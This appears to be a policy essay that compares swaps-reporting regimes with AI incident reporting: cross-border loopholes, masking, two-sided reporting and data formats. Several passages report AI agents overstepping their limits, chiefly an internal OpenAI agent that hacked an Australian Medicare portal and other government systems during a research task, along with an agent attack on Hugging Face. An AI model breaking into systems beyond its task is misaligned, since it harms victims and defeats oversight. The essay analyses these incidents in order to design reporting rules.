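By mid-2014 the five biggest US banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, according to a derivatives lawyer whom Levinson quotes. The US banks' monthly volume of euro interest rate swaps traded with other dealers fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. Levinson calls these figures misleading because the banks were trading as vigorously as ever through London.

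Greenberger describes cases in which a bank's US staff arranged and executed swaps in the United States, and the bank then assigned the swaps to its foreign affiliate.

It is less clear how much of the risk moved. Investors told Levinson that prices barely changed when they gave up the parent's promise. They may have assumed that the parent would rescue its affiliate anyway, or they may have had no choice. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

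These trades disappeared less completely from official records than from the market statistics. Levinson notes that US banks' foreign operations still had to report their swaps to a repository. Greenberger is less careful on this point and writes as if an affiliate without a guarantee could leave Dodd-Frank altogether. A CFTC analyst could have found the trades in the repository, as long as the records linked the London affiliate to its New York parent. This is a good reason to make a reporting duty reach further than the conduct rules that accompany it. The regulator can then still see a firm that escapes the conduct rules and measure how much business has moved.

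### The banks' reasons and the CFTC's response

The banks said they were responding to their customers. Executives told Levinson that European trading platforms were turning US banks away to avoid CFTC oversight, and that foreign clients were threatening to take their business to other banks. Both problems were probably real. Madigan, in *100% not guaranteed*, reported that one big US bank had removed guarantees from its London affiliate's contracts with around 20 foreign dealers, which freed both the affiliate and the dealers from the US rules.

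The industry also argued that the trades were still regulated. ISDA's *A decent weekend. Not much going on…* pointed out that they fell under the authorities of the country where they took place, and predicted little difference between major jurisdictions on clearing, reporting and collateral. A securities industry lobby argued in a private memo that regulators should encourage the removal of guarantees because it reduced the risk of losses reaching the United States. That would be true if a parent let its affiliate fail, but AIG's London affiliate had shown that such losses can end up with US taxpayers.

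AFR, a coalition that lobbies for stricter financial rules, had warned the CFTC of this problem in 2012. It said that letting banks classify affiliates as non-guaranteed could create "a truly major loophole".

The CFTC dealt with the simpler half of the problem first. In November 2013 it told US-based traders that they must follow its rules if they arranged, negotiated or executed a deal, even for an overseas affiliate, according to a news summary from ABI, an institute for bankruptcy professionals. The guarantees took longer. American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury* reported that the agency began to hear about them in early 2014 and wrote to five banks for details that July. Timothy Massad, then the CFTC's chairman, proposed applying the agency's rules to the banks' foreign units even where the parent was not explicitly responsible for the trades (Fox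 Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks*). His formal proposal of June 2015 dealt only with collateral.

In October 2016, the CFTC proposed a broader rule that would have closed both loopholes, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office in January 2017. It dropped the proposal in 2020 when it wrote new cross-border rules. The proposal had been pending for more than three years, compared with the year or so the banks had needed to change their contracts.

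### Relief for foreign dealers and missing names

The CFTC's staff deliberately created another gap. A bank based outside the United States must register with the CFTC as a swap dealer if it does enough business with Americans, and a registered dealer would normally have to report its swaps with non-US parties too. In December 2013 the staff gave no-action relief to registered dealers from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and Switzerland, saying they would not recommend enforcement if these dealers did not report those swaps to American repositories. The staff later extended the relief several times.

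The relief was reasonable for most trades. If a dealer in Paris sells a swap to a manufacturer in Munich, the EU already receives a report, and a second one to the CFTC would add little. But if the dealer fails because of its European swaps, its American customers lose money too, and the CFTC has seen only the American part of its business.

The relief did not cover dealers in US banking groups, or swaps with an affiliate that a US company guaranteed. So when a US bank removed its guarantee of an affiliate, the foreign dealer on the other side of the trade could also stop reporting the trade in the United States.

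Some other swaps reached the repositories without the name of one party. Privacy and bank secrecy laws in several countries forbade banks to give a client's name to a foreign authority, or required them to get the client's consent first. CFTC staff let firms replace the name with a code, a practice known as masking. A masked report still gives the size and terms of the trade, so regulators can include it in market totals, but they can't use it to tell that one client is building a large position. Suppose a fund has $2 billion of swaps with each of three banks, and each bank masks the fund's name with its own code. An analyst would see three clients with $2 billion each instead of one with $6 billion.

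Clancy's *Data fragmentation hampers oversight* lists local privacy laws among the obstacles that kept supervisors from seeing the market clearly. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, found such barriers in many of its members when it reviewed trade reporting in 2015. It told them to remove the barriers by June 2018 and to end masking by the end of that year. Those deadlines fell almost a decade after the G20 leaders promised in Pittsburgh to have these trades reported.

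AI reports could run into similar laws. If a developer's agent enters a foreign hospital's network, the developer may hold logs containing patients' details that it can't lawfully send abroad. A reporting law can let the developer leave out those details but require it to say which law prevents their disclosure. If a victim's name must be withheld, every developer should use the same code for that victim, so that an official can see when several agents have attacked one organisation.

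### Archegos and the Brexit break

Banks can also leave a reporting regime without changing anything about their business. Banks in the UK reported their derivatives under EU rules until the end of 2020, and under a separate British version after that. The switch caused the apparent drop in Archegos's exposure that ESMA's study set aside, and it came just before the fund expanded rapidly.

Such a break can be misleading. In an invented example, a fund has $6 billion of swaps with British banks and $4 billion with banks in the EU. The EU's records show $10 billion on the last day of December and $4 billion on the first working day of January. By March the fund has doubled both positions, to a real total of $20 billion, but the EU's records show only $8 billion. Because that is less than in December, an automatic alarm set to trigger when a fund's exposure passes its previous peak would not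 go off.

The analyst can fix this by comparing only the banks that report in both periods. Their total goes from $4 billion to $8 billion, which gives the right growth rate but the wrong size. To get the size right, the EU would need the British data. *Could global regulators miss another Archegos whale?*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, also makes the point that spotting a dangerous build-up in swaps requires access to data across borders.

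California could cause a similar break in its figures. If some developers switch to reporting under an equivalent federal standard, as SB 53 may allow, the state's annual summary would show fewer incidents, and a reader could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in safety. Any published count should be accompanied by the number of developers reporting in each period and the reasons any stopped.

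### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events, using emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent could read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

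OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company reported a "security vulnerability" to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the email the following afternoon and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

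The news took 92 days to reach the top of the government. About 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it sent the email, and nine more inside the government. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have been due by 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI sent it. A deadline that runs from discovery could not have shortened the first and longest delay, as was also the case with Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

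Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent had also reached three other Australian government systems that month, according to a *Guardian* report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

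### Countries that host no frontier developer

Most countries are in Australia's position, because developers in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) recorded the rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions that have influence over AI but host no frontier developer. They also noted where they had confirmed that no rule existed. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law.

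Incident-reporting duties in these places mostly come from older regimes written for other purposes. They fall on organisations that the state already supervised, such as banks, online platforms and companies that use AI in their products. These duties work if an Australian bank's chatbot leaks customer data, because the bank must report the leak to its regulator. They would not have worked for the Medicare breach, because no Australian organisation was using the agent. The only Australian party was the victim, which did not know that anything had happened.

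A rule about domestic use doesn't help with an agent that comes from a company's internal research abroad and that nobody in the country chose to use. This weakens the analyst Anton Leicht's argument, discussed by Schwab and colleagues, that countries without a frontier developer can do little to constrain those who build the models and should concentrate on how people use AI at home. Leicht may still be right about the politics, since the US government guards its control over American AI companies.

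### What Australia proposes

On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny quotes the most relevant ones. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The fourth also covers near misses, with suggested protections for developers who disclose them. These would resemble existing rules that limit what officials may do with information a company volunteers about a cyberattack. The government hasn't published the review itself.

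Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and he plans to introduce a bill in 2027. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the bill would cover all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and require them to notify the government of incidents quickly and keep security controls in place throughout development. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models.

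The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes safeguards that companies must follow "when operating in Australia", and their reach depends on what "operating" means. On a narrow reading, it covers only what a company does in the country, such as selling a chatbot there. An internal agent on a research task overseas would then fall outside the law. On a broad reading, a company that sells anything in Australia must report whatever its models do to Australians. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June incident would have breached the new laws. The bill's drafters should make sure that such an incident would be a breach.

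### Ways to define reach

A law can make its reporting duty depend on where the developer is based, where the model runs, where the company sells, where the harm occurs, or whether one company controls another. The table applies each test to the Medicare breach, assuming Australia had a law requiring reports of break-ins by AI agents.

| The law covers | Would Australia have been owed a report? | How activity could escape |
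|---|---|---|
| Developers based in the country | No, because OpenAI is based in the United States | The developer sets up elsewhere |
| Models that run in the country | Only if OpenAI ran the agent on Australian servers | The developer moves the computing |
| Companies that operate in the country | Yes on a broad reading, no on a narrow one | The developer has no local business |
| Incidents that affect people or systems in the country | Yes | The developer does not trace which systems its agent reached |
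| Every company in a group, if any of them is covered | Yes, if an OpenAI company was covered and the duty included the group's actions abroad | The developer uses a contractor that it does not control |

The first test suits California, where several of the leading developers are based, but it leaves other governments dependent on the home state's definitions and its willingness to share reports. SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if it had, the act does not list foreign governments among the bodies to which California may pass a report.

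A company can easily change where its model runs. Swaps offer a close parallel. In 2012, Goldman Sachs asked clients for standing permission to move their trades between its affiliates around the world, so that a deal struck in New York in the morning could belong to its London or Singapore office by the afternoon. A developer can move an agent between data centres even faster, and may do so for ordinary reasons such as price. Reports should therefore include the location of the computing, but that location shouldn't determine whether a report is due.

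The place where the harm falls is the best of these tests for a country like Australia, because a company can't move the victim. The duty should cover systems that an agent targets as well as those it enters, because the agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare did no harm but was the first sign of what the agent was about to do. The test works only if the developer finds out which systems its agents have contacted. A law could require developers to keep records of the outside systems that their agents contact, and to check those records at fixed intervals. OpenAI's review in August shows that such a check is possible even across billions of runs.

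Control matters because AI companies, like banks, can divide themselves into affiliates. A developer in San Francisco could set up a subsidiary in Singapore to test its unreleased agents. If the law covered only the company that employs the testers, and only when that company is in the United States, it would not cover these tests. Relying on a contract in which the parent accepts responsibility for the subsidiary would be a poor remedy, because the two companies could cancel it, as the banks did. The law could instead cover any company that a developer controls and any other company to which it gives an unreleased model, since ownership and access to the model are harder to give up than a contract.

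The last two tests work best together. A developer would report to its home authority wherever in its corporate group the incident happened, and also to the authority of each country whose systems the agent targeted. A country has little power over a foreign company with no local customers, so the home state's law should also impose the second duty. California could require its developers to notify affected governments abroad, which would cost the state almost nothing.

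The main objection is duplication. An agent that probes servers in 30 countries could set off 30 reports in 30 formats, a larger version of the split between the CFTC and the SEC. One short form that every country accepts would remove most of this duplication. Countries could also agree that a report to the home authority meets every country's requirement, an approach that derivatives regulators call substituted compliance. For reporting, this works only if the home authority promptly passes the report on. Otherwise the victim's government doesn't receive information that already exists, as happened to Australia in August.

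### Requiring notice when activity moves

Whatever test a law uses, some activity will move beyond its reach, and the company should tell the regulator when that happens. Bank of America told its clients that from 25 November 2014 all its swaps in euros and sterling would go through its London affiliate, Merrill Lynch International. If banks had been required to send such notices to the CFTC as well, the agency could have counted the trades as they left. Instead, in the spring of 2015, analysts at a London data firm were still trying to work out why, by Levinson's account, hundreds of billions of dollars of trades had seemingly vanished.

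For AI, the equivalent is for each developer to file an annual list of every group company and contractor that trains, tests or runs its most capable models, with the country where each one works. The developer would send a correction within a few days if it moved a significant part of that work or if one of the listed companies stopped being covered. The correction would name the new location and the authority there, if any, that now receives the reports. If the developer entered "none" for the authority, the regulator would know that the work was continuing unreported.

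## Choosing who must report

A swap has two parties, and either could report it. The United States makes one of them responsible, while the European Union generally makes both. The European rule costs more, but it gives regulators a chance to notice when a report is missing. The drafters of an AI law must decide whether that chance is worth the extra cost, and who could supply the second report.

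### How the US picks one party

US rules tend to place the reporting duty on the party more likely to have a reporting system. Under the rule in the eCFR, if only one party is a swap dealer, the dealer reports. If neither party is a dealer or other large registered participant, a financial firm reports ahead of a non-financial one, so a hedge fund that trades with a manufacturer must file. Two parties of the same rank must agree on which will report. If they trade away from a regulated platform, they must make that choice a term of the swap.

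Trades with foreign parties are an exception. If a Texan oil producer trades with a Swiss fund and neither is a dealer, the oil producer must report because it is the only US person, though the fund may well be better equipped.

The duty to report can also pass from one firm to another. When a dealer transfers its side of a swap to another firm, the rule selects a reporting party again from the two that remain. With a cleared swap, the duty moves almost at once, because the clearing house replaces the original with two new swaps, one with each party, and reports those itself. ISDA and SIFMA complain in *Comments on Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data* (2026) that "orphaned" records of the original swaps have built up and made the data worse. An orphaned record is the opposite of a silent gap, since the regulator sees a swap that no longer exists, but it shows how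 a record can go wrong when the duty moves between firms.

The two trade associations were answering the CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026). In it, the agencies ask whether to change the ranking and whether the SEC should copy a CFTC rule that makes trading platforms report the uncleared swaps they host. The SEC currently assigns that duty to one of the parties to the swap.

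A US reporting party may hire another company to send its reports, but it remains "fully responsible" for them. The reporting party must also send the swap's unique code to the other party by the reporting deadline. A manufacturer that never receives a code has a reason to ask its bank whether it reported the trade, though many manufacturers probably wouldn't notice that the code was missing.

### What a second report can reveal

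Suppose banks make 1,000 swaps with one another, and each bank fails to report 5% of its swaps at random. If only one party to each swap has to report, about 50 swaps leave no record. If both have to, only two or three leave no record, and about 95 have one report instead of two. The regulator can see those 95 and ask the other bank why it didn't report.

Two-sided reporting works only if the two parties make mistakes independently. If both accept the same legal opinion that a product is out of scope, neither will report it. Both must also be within the regulator's reach. *Using mismatches in dual-sided reporting in EMIR to improve DQ* (2026), an abstract for a statistics conference, explains that British data follow the two-sided rule when both parties are domiciled in the UK. A London bank's swap with a New York fund would therefore produce only one report.

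Delegation can also remove the separation. When an EU financial firm trades with a non-financial company whose derivatives business is below a set size, EMIR makes the financial firm "solely responsible, and legally liable" for reporting on behalf of both. The company must supply any details that the financial firm could not be expected to have, and is responsible only for those details. An American firm that hires a reporting service, by contrast, remains responsible for its reporting.

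The EU arrangement spares small companies a lot of work. But one firm writes both reports, so if its software drops a trade, both go missing. If every swap in the example worked this way, all 50 unreported swaps would be missing from the records, with no lone report to reveal them.

### The industry's case against the second report

Financial firms want the EU to adopt the American model of single-sided reporting. AFME, FIA, GFXD and ISDA's *Joint trade association response to the ESMA Call for Evidence* (2025) argues that this would cut the number of reports and spare the parties from exchanging codes. It would also end the work of pairing two reports and comparing them field by field.

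ISDA asked its members about their reporting costs, and 17 firms replied. According to ISDA's *Supplementary feedback for the ESMA Call for Evidence* (2025), firms that reported fewer than a million derivatives transactions a month paid an average of €9.07 per transaction, while larger firms paid €0.30. Every firm needs the same basic systems and controls, and small firms spread the cost over fewer trades. Respondents thought the biggest benefit of single-sided reporting would be ending pairing and matching. The sample is small and these firms have an obvious interest in the answer, but an independent study for ESMA also found that reconciling the two reports was one of the main costs.

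ISDA makes the fullest version of the argument in *Why streamlining of transaction reporting by adoption of Single Sided Reporting*, published in April 2026. A leading repository's figures put the matching success rate at only 81.2%, but ISDA says that many mismatches don't affect what either party owes. The parties' systems describe the same trade differently, and firms now have to reconcile well over 100 fields. EU law already requires the parties to confirm their trades and compare their portfolios, and they also exchange collateral and payments, which go wrong if their records disagree. ISDA would have clearing houses report all cleared trades. It thinks regulators need worry only about trades that are both uncleared and manually confirmed, which are a tiny part of the market and almost always involve a bank or broker that would report anyway.

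ISDA's argument is persuasive about accuracy but doesn't deal with missing reports. A regulator learns little when two banks type the name of an index differently, and ESMA itself now sees scope to stop comparing that field. But two firms can confirm a swap, exchange collateral on it and settle every payment without either of them reporting it to a repository.

### What ESMA recommended

In June 2025, ESMA asked for evidence on how to simplify transaction reporting, and it received 108 responses, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*. ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), published on 2 July, estimates that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on three overlapping sets of rules, which cover derivatives, securities trades and securities lending. The public authorities that took part in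 the study spend about €19 million a year handling the same data, less than a fiftieth of what firms spend to supply it.

The main recommendation is to merge the three regimes so that firms "report once", meaning that a firm would no longer report the same trade under several laws. The phrase does not mean single-sided reporting. ESMA expects the merger to cut annual costs by 22% to 24%.

ESMA rejected a full move to single-sided reporting because regulators would lose the independent information they use to check whether the data are complete. It recommends more delegation instead. A financial firm would report for both sides whenever it traded with a non-financial company, whatever that company's size. Repositories could stop reconciling reports where one firm was responsible for both reports. For other pairs of firms, later rules would assign reporting to the "most sophisticated" party,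 possibly with both still reporting some of the data. The two-sided rule remains in force unless EU legislators approve the change.

This compromise would preserve less independent information than it seems to. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of the firms required to report, but account for less than 10% of reported trades. Since the smaller ones already leave reporting to their banks, the compromise would mainly affect those with large derivatives businesses, whose independent reports are probably the most useful. ISDA points out that two versions of a trade from the same party "will naturally always match". A better option would be to ask the larger companies only for a list of their open trades by code, which would cost much less than a full report and could still reveal a trade that the bank had missed.

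### Who could be the second party for AI

A useful second reporter would learn of an AI incident without the developer's help and have some reason to report it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that no single actor can see every sign of an incident, because the signs are spread across many organisations, and list how to divide responsibility for monitoring as an open problem. There are at least six candidates for the second reporter.

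The business that deploys a model is the nearest equivalent to the other party to a swap. It has a contract with the developer, some logs of its own, and customers who complain. It can see what an agent did in its systems, but not why the model behaved that way, whether other businesses had the same problem, or what happened before release. A report could expose the business to lawsuits and annoy a supplier it depends on, so a voluntary system would probably miss a lot. The EU's AI Act requires a business that identifies a serious incident while using a high-risk system to tell the provider first and then the authorities. California's SB 53 imposes no such duty on deployers.

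Victims have a stronger reason to complain, but they often know little about the cause, as was the case for Hugging Face, or notice nothing, as was the case for the agency that runs Australia's Medicare. A company may also prefer not to admit that someone broke into its systems. Laws on data breaches and disclosure to investors sometimes require it to, but those reports are not designed to help an AI regulator.

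A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and often which outside addresses the customer's machines contact. It normally can't tell what an agent was supposed to be doing, and customers expect it to keep their business confidential. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Cloud providers would be more useful for capability reports than for incident reports. If they had to tell the state about very large training runs, officials could find developers that had never registered. This rule would miss developers that own their data centres, and some cloud companies build frontier models themselves.

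Outside evaluators can examine a model before anyone uses it or is harmed by it, but only as far as the developer allows, as with METR and Redwood Research's limited review at OpenAI. An evaluator that reports what it finds may lose access to the developer's next model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours to protect evaluators from legal action over their research, but these would not make a developer give them access again. A law could go further and void any contract term that stops an evaluator from reporting a serious incident to the state.

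Employees may be the only people who can see an incident that stays inside a developer. Some of OpenAI's staff, for example, saw its agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But each team may see only part of an incident, and an employee who speaks up risks losing their job and perhaps valuable shares. Whistleblower protection makes losing the job less likely, but someone still has to decide that a strange log entry is worth reporting.

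Members of the public are best placed to notice harm spread thinly over many people, such as a chatbot giving thousands of users the same dangerous advice. But each user sees only one conversation and may not know which model produced it. Members of the public also have no duty to report and usually little to gain, so one public incident database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. Sidhu and colleagues found little research on how to help people without technical knowledge file useful reports.

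A second bank can reveal a missing swap report, but none of these six could do the same for every AI incident. Deployers and victims can do so only when the model has affected somebody outside the developer. Otherwise, the state depends on employees and evaluators, who have the most to lose by reporting.

### Proposals to combine reporters

Dixon and Frase made an early case for using several kinds of reporter in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They studied reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In AI, they found only two organisations actively collecting reports from the public. They proposed three channels: mandatory reports from organisations the law covers, voluntary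 reports on incidents it doesn't cover, and an easy way for the public and journalists to report. A central authority would set minimum standards for all three so that officials could combine the results, and an independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

In the California report, which Governor Newsom commissioned in September 2024, Bommasani and colleagues treat whistleblowers, outside evaluators and reports of harm after release as complementary sources, because developers alone disclose too little. They add that existing regulators could often deal with the harms these reports reveal, without new powers over AI. SB 53, which became law three months after the report appeared, requires developers to report incidents and lets the public do so, but it leaves out deployers, the most likely source of a second report.

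When Sidhu and colleagues published their paper in July 2026, researchers still disagreed about how far mandatory reporting should extend and what a report was for. Some wanted reports to include enough detail to explain the cause of an incident, while others wanted only enough to show that it needed investigation.

The European experience strongly suggests that a second reporter should file a short report. Financial firms spend a lot of money explaining why two long reports differ, when the regulator first needs to know that both exist. A deployer could send a notice that gives the time, the model, the system affected and a contact, and leave the developer to explain the causes.

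### One incident and three reporters

Suppose a developer called Alder sells access to a frontier model. Birch, a purchasing company, uses the model as an agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent gets past the login page of Cedar, a small supplier, and downloads its customer list. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small, so SB 53 would not require a report.

Under a better law, any break-in by an AI agent would be reportable. The developer would have to file the full report, because it can check whether its model has done the same thing elsewhere. The deployer would have to file a short notice, and the victim could choose whether to report.

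| Company | What it knows | What it files | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, the victim | On Wednesday 9 June it finds the download and an unfamiliar network address | A voluntary notice to the state, which replies with a reference number | Wednesday 9 June |
| Birch, the deployer | At noon on Thursday 10 June Cedar traces the address to Birch and calls; Birch's logs show the agent at work | A message to Alder within 24 hours, and a short notice to the state within 72 hours | By noon on Friday 11 June and noon on Sunday 13 June |
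| Alder, the developer | It receives Birch's message at noon on Friday 11 June | A first notice within 72 hours, and a full report within 15 days covering the cause and any similar cases | By noon on Monday 14 June and by 26 June |

Cedar gives its reference number to Birch, Birch passes it to Alder, and each company quotes it in everything it files. If Cedar had noticed nothing, Birch's notice would have created the number instead. The state sends a receipt to every company that a report names, much as a US swap dealer must send the trade's code to the other party. Birch may hire a law firm to write its notice, but Alder may not file for Birch, because the state would then have only Alder's account.

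If Alder files nothing by noon on Monday, the state already has notices about the break-in from Birch and Cedar, and Birch's notice names Alder's model. If Birch also files nothing, the state has only Cedar's notice and a network address, and would have to ask the cloud provider which customer was using that address. If Cedar never notices the download and Birch files nothing, the state will learn of it only if Alder finds and reports it, or if an employee of either company comes forward.

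Birch has a dated copy of its message, so the law can also use the message's arrival to start Alder's 72-hour deadline.

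## Making reports readable and making sure they are read

A regulator can see very little even when firms file every report on time. The CFTC was nearly in that situation in March 2013, less than three months after the first dealers began reporting their swaps.

### The whale that nobody could find

O'Malia (2013), in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, told securities lawyers that CFTC staff could not find the "London Whale" in their data files. This was the market's nickname for Bruno Iksil, a JP Morgan trader in London who dealt in enormous amounts of credit default swaps on indices of companies. Treasury & Risk's *JP Morgan Misled Regulator, Investors* (2013) gives a Senate subcommittee's figures. The net notional amount of Iksil's book grew from $51 billion in late 2011 to $157 billion in late March 2012, when trading stopped. He had acquired more than $80 billion of one thinly traded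 index, about half of that market, which made it hard to find buyers. JP Morgan lost over $6 billion.

A position that large should be the easiest kind to find. The test was slightly unfair, because Iksil stopped trading nine months before dealers had to start reporting, so the files may have held few of his positions. But the problems O'Malia described would have made a new position of that size just as hard to find.

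The CFTC had told firms what to report but not in what format, so more than 70 dealers sent records in the formats of their own internal systems. One dealer might write 5 April as 04/05 and another as 05/04, and a program that read both as month first would put one of the swaps in May. The rules also required over a thousand data fields for each swap, and many of the fields arrived empty. The agency was receiving records of only thousands of swaps a day, but its programs all crashed when loading the records.

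*Disruptive Data* (O'Malia, 2014) reported that a year later the CFTC had no single database combining the four repositories to which firms could report. To search for swaps, its staff had to open each repository's website, enter search terms, request a report and scroll through 200 or more columns for each swap. Two economists worked full time to produce one weekly summary of the market. The agency still struggled to measure the risks the most important firms were taking.

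O'Malia often criticised how the agency had written its rules, but a later chairman, Tarbert (2020), agreed with him about the result, calling the system unworkable in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Rules*. By September 2014 O'Malia had left to run ISDA, and Profit & Loss' *Solving the Big Problem with Big Data* (2014) quotes him as saying that compliance was high but "the utilisation of the data is relatively low".

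The industry was partly responsible for this. An executive at one repository told the magazine that regulators had received a lot of advice not to be "overly prescriptive" and to let the market work out how to send the data. Leaving this to the market saved each dealer the cost of changing its systems, but the CFTC then had to translate more than 70 formats.

### Three codes and a shorter form

The repairs began with identifying codes. A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, a large bank may have one for the parent and one for each subsidiary that trades. Regulators wanted such a code after struggling to trace exposures to Lehman Brothers in 2008. Each trade also has its own code, a unique transaction identifier (UTI). A unique product identifier (UPI) shows what kind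 of contract it is, such as a credit default swap on a particular index.

Suppose a Paris fund called Kestrel buys credit protection from a New York bank twice on the same day. The bank reports both trades to a US repository. The fund has so far reported only one of them, to a European repository. (The codes in the table are much shorter than real ones.)

| Report | Repository | Buyer, as written | Contract, as written | Amount | LEI | UPI | UTI |
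|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US | Kestrel Fund | US credit index 9 | $100 million | K1 | P1 | T1 |
| 2 | European | Fonds Kestrel | Index US, series 9 | 100,000,000 | K1 | P1 | T1 |
| 3 | US | KSTRL | IG9 | $100m | K1 | P1 | T2 |

Without the last three columns, an analyst can't tell how much protection the fund has bought. Adding up the rows gives $300 million. If the analyst assumes three reports with the same date and size describe one trade, the total is $100 million. With the codes, the analyst can work out the correct total, $200 million. The LEI shows that the three names belong to one fund, and the UPI shows that the contracts are the same kind. The UTI shows that both sides reported trade T1, and that T2 is a separate trade.

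An analyst without unique transaction identifiers (UTIs) has to guess which reports describe the same trade. The Financial Stability Board's consultation paper *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) suggests treating reports with the same parties, terms and times as duplicates and accepting some errors. This is impossible if a repository has removed all the names. The repository must then remove the UTIs too, because each contains a code that identifies one of the firms. It is also impossible to remove duplicates after a repository has combined individual trades into totals.

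The CFTC started with a small fix in August 2013, when its staff issued guidance on 30 data fields for credit default swaps. By late 2014, an executive at one of the four repositories told Profit & Loss that the agency could now combine data on those swaps from all four and produce reports. He had an interest in saying so, but 30 fields with agreed meanings were plausibly more useful than a thousand fields without them.

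The full repair took much longer. In September 2020 the commissioners unanimously approved three new rules on swap data, as CFTC (2020) announced. The rules cut the number of fields from hundreds, and sometimes thousands, to 128 and replaced an American code with the UTI. They also required dealers to report the collateral behind uncleared swaps for the first time. The old rules had collected a vast amount of data but left out this collateral, which is one of the most useful facts for judging whether a firm could survive a loss.

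Firms were supposed to comply with the new rules by 25 May 2022. A CFTC no-action letter gave them until 5 December 2022 if they kept to the old rules, and until December 2023 for some provisions on very large trades (CFTC 2022). The product code came later still. The CFTC chose a unique product identifier (UPI) system for credit, equity, currency and interest rate swaps (CFTC 2023), and both the CFTC and the SEC began to require it on 29 January 2024 (OFR 2024). The CFTC had so far only proposed to extend the code to commodity swaps (CFTC 2023).

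The shorter form therefore arrived almost ten years after the first reports, and the product code arrived eleven years after them. By the time the CFTC knew what it wanted, every dealer had built a reporting system around different requirements. Good formats do eventually help. By 2022, Europe's data were clear enough for ESMA to trace Archegos's positions.

### Combining the databases

Governments had let companies compete to run repositories, and by September 2014 there were 25 operating or announced in 11 jurisdictions (FSB, 2014). The FSB's final study compared ways of combining their data. Governments could build one central database, or a central index that would find records in the local databases and fetch them when needed. The FSB judged either option far better than the only method then available, which was for each authority to gather raw data and combine it alone.

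The industry was unenthusiastic about the idea. O'Malia called a global repository "a nice vision for the future". An executive at CME, which ran one of the American repositories and might have lost business to a global one, told Profit & Loss that the idea was not feasible without a global regulator. He had a point, since someone would have had to decide who could see which records. But it was also difficult to combine the records of the four American repositories, which all served one regulator under one law.

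A year later, the FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) found 20 repositories in operation. Each could set its own data formats and require its own accounts and legal documents, so every additional repository made the market more work to examine. Comparing the repositories' figures with other statistics on market size, reviewers found signs that some trades were counted more than once. Many authorities had never handled such detailed data and were still learning to use it. Some were waiting for the data to improve before fully committing to build the necessary skills and tools.

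Waiting was probably a mistake, because people find errors in data mostly by trying to use them. The review found the most progress where regulators, repositories and firms worked on quality together. In the EU and Hong Kong, for example, regulators first settled which fields a firm could properly leave blank, then added checks on whether the entries in different fields made sense together.

The review also found that many authorities could not see the data. In India, only the central bank could legally look at the national repository. In the United States, only the CFTC had access to the data in repositories registered with it. The law required any other authority that wanted direct access to indemnify both the repository and the CFTC against certain legal costs. Congress repealed that condition a month after the review appeared. Many countries allowed a foreign regulator to ask the local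 one for data, but there was no working example, partly because nobody had asked.

### Naming a model, an agent and an incident

AI developers will send far fewer reports than swap dealers, so an official will be able to read each one. Language models can also convert reports between formats, which would have prevented much of the CFTC's trouble in 2013. But no person or machine could tell from the names and amounts alone which of Kestrel's reports described the same trade, so a reporting law has to require that information from the start.

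The same problem will arise in January 2027, when one incident may lead to reports in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. If each state publishes only a yearly total, anyone who adds the totals together will count some incidents several times.

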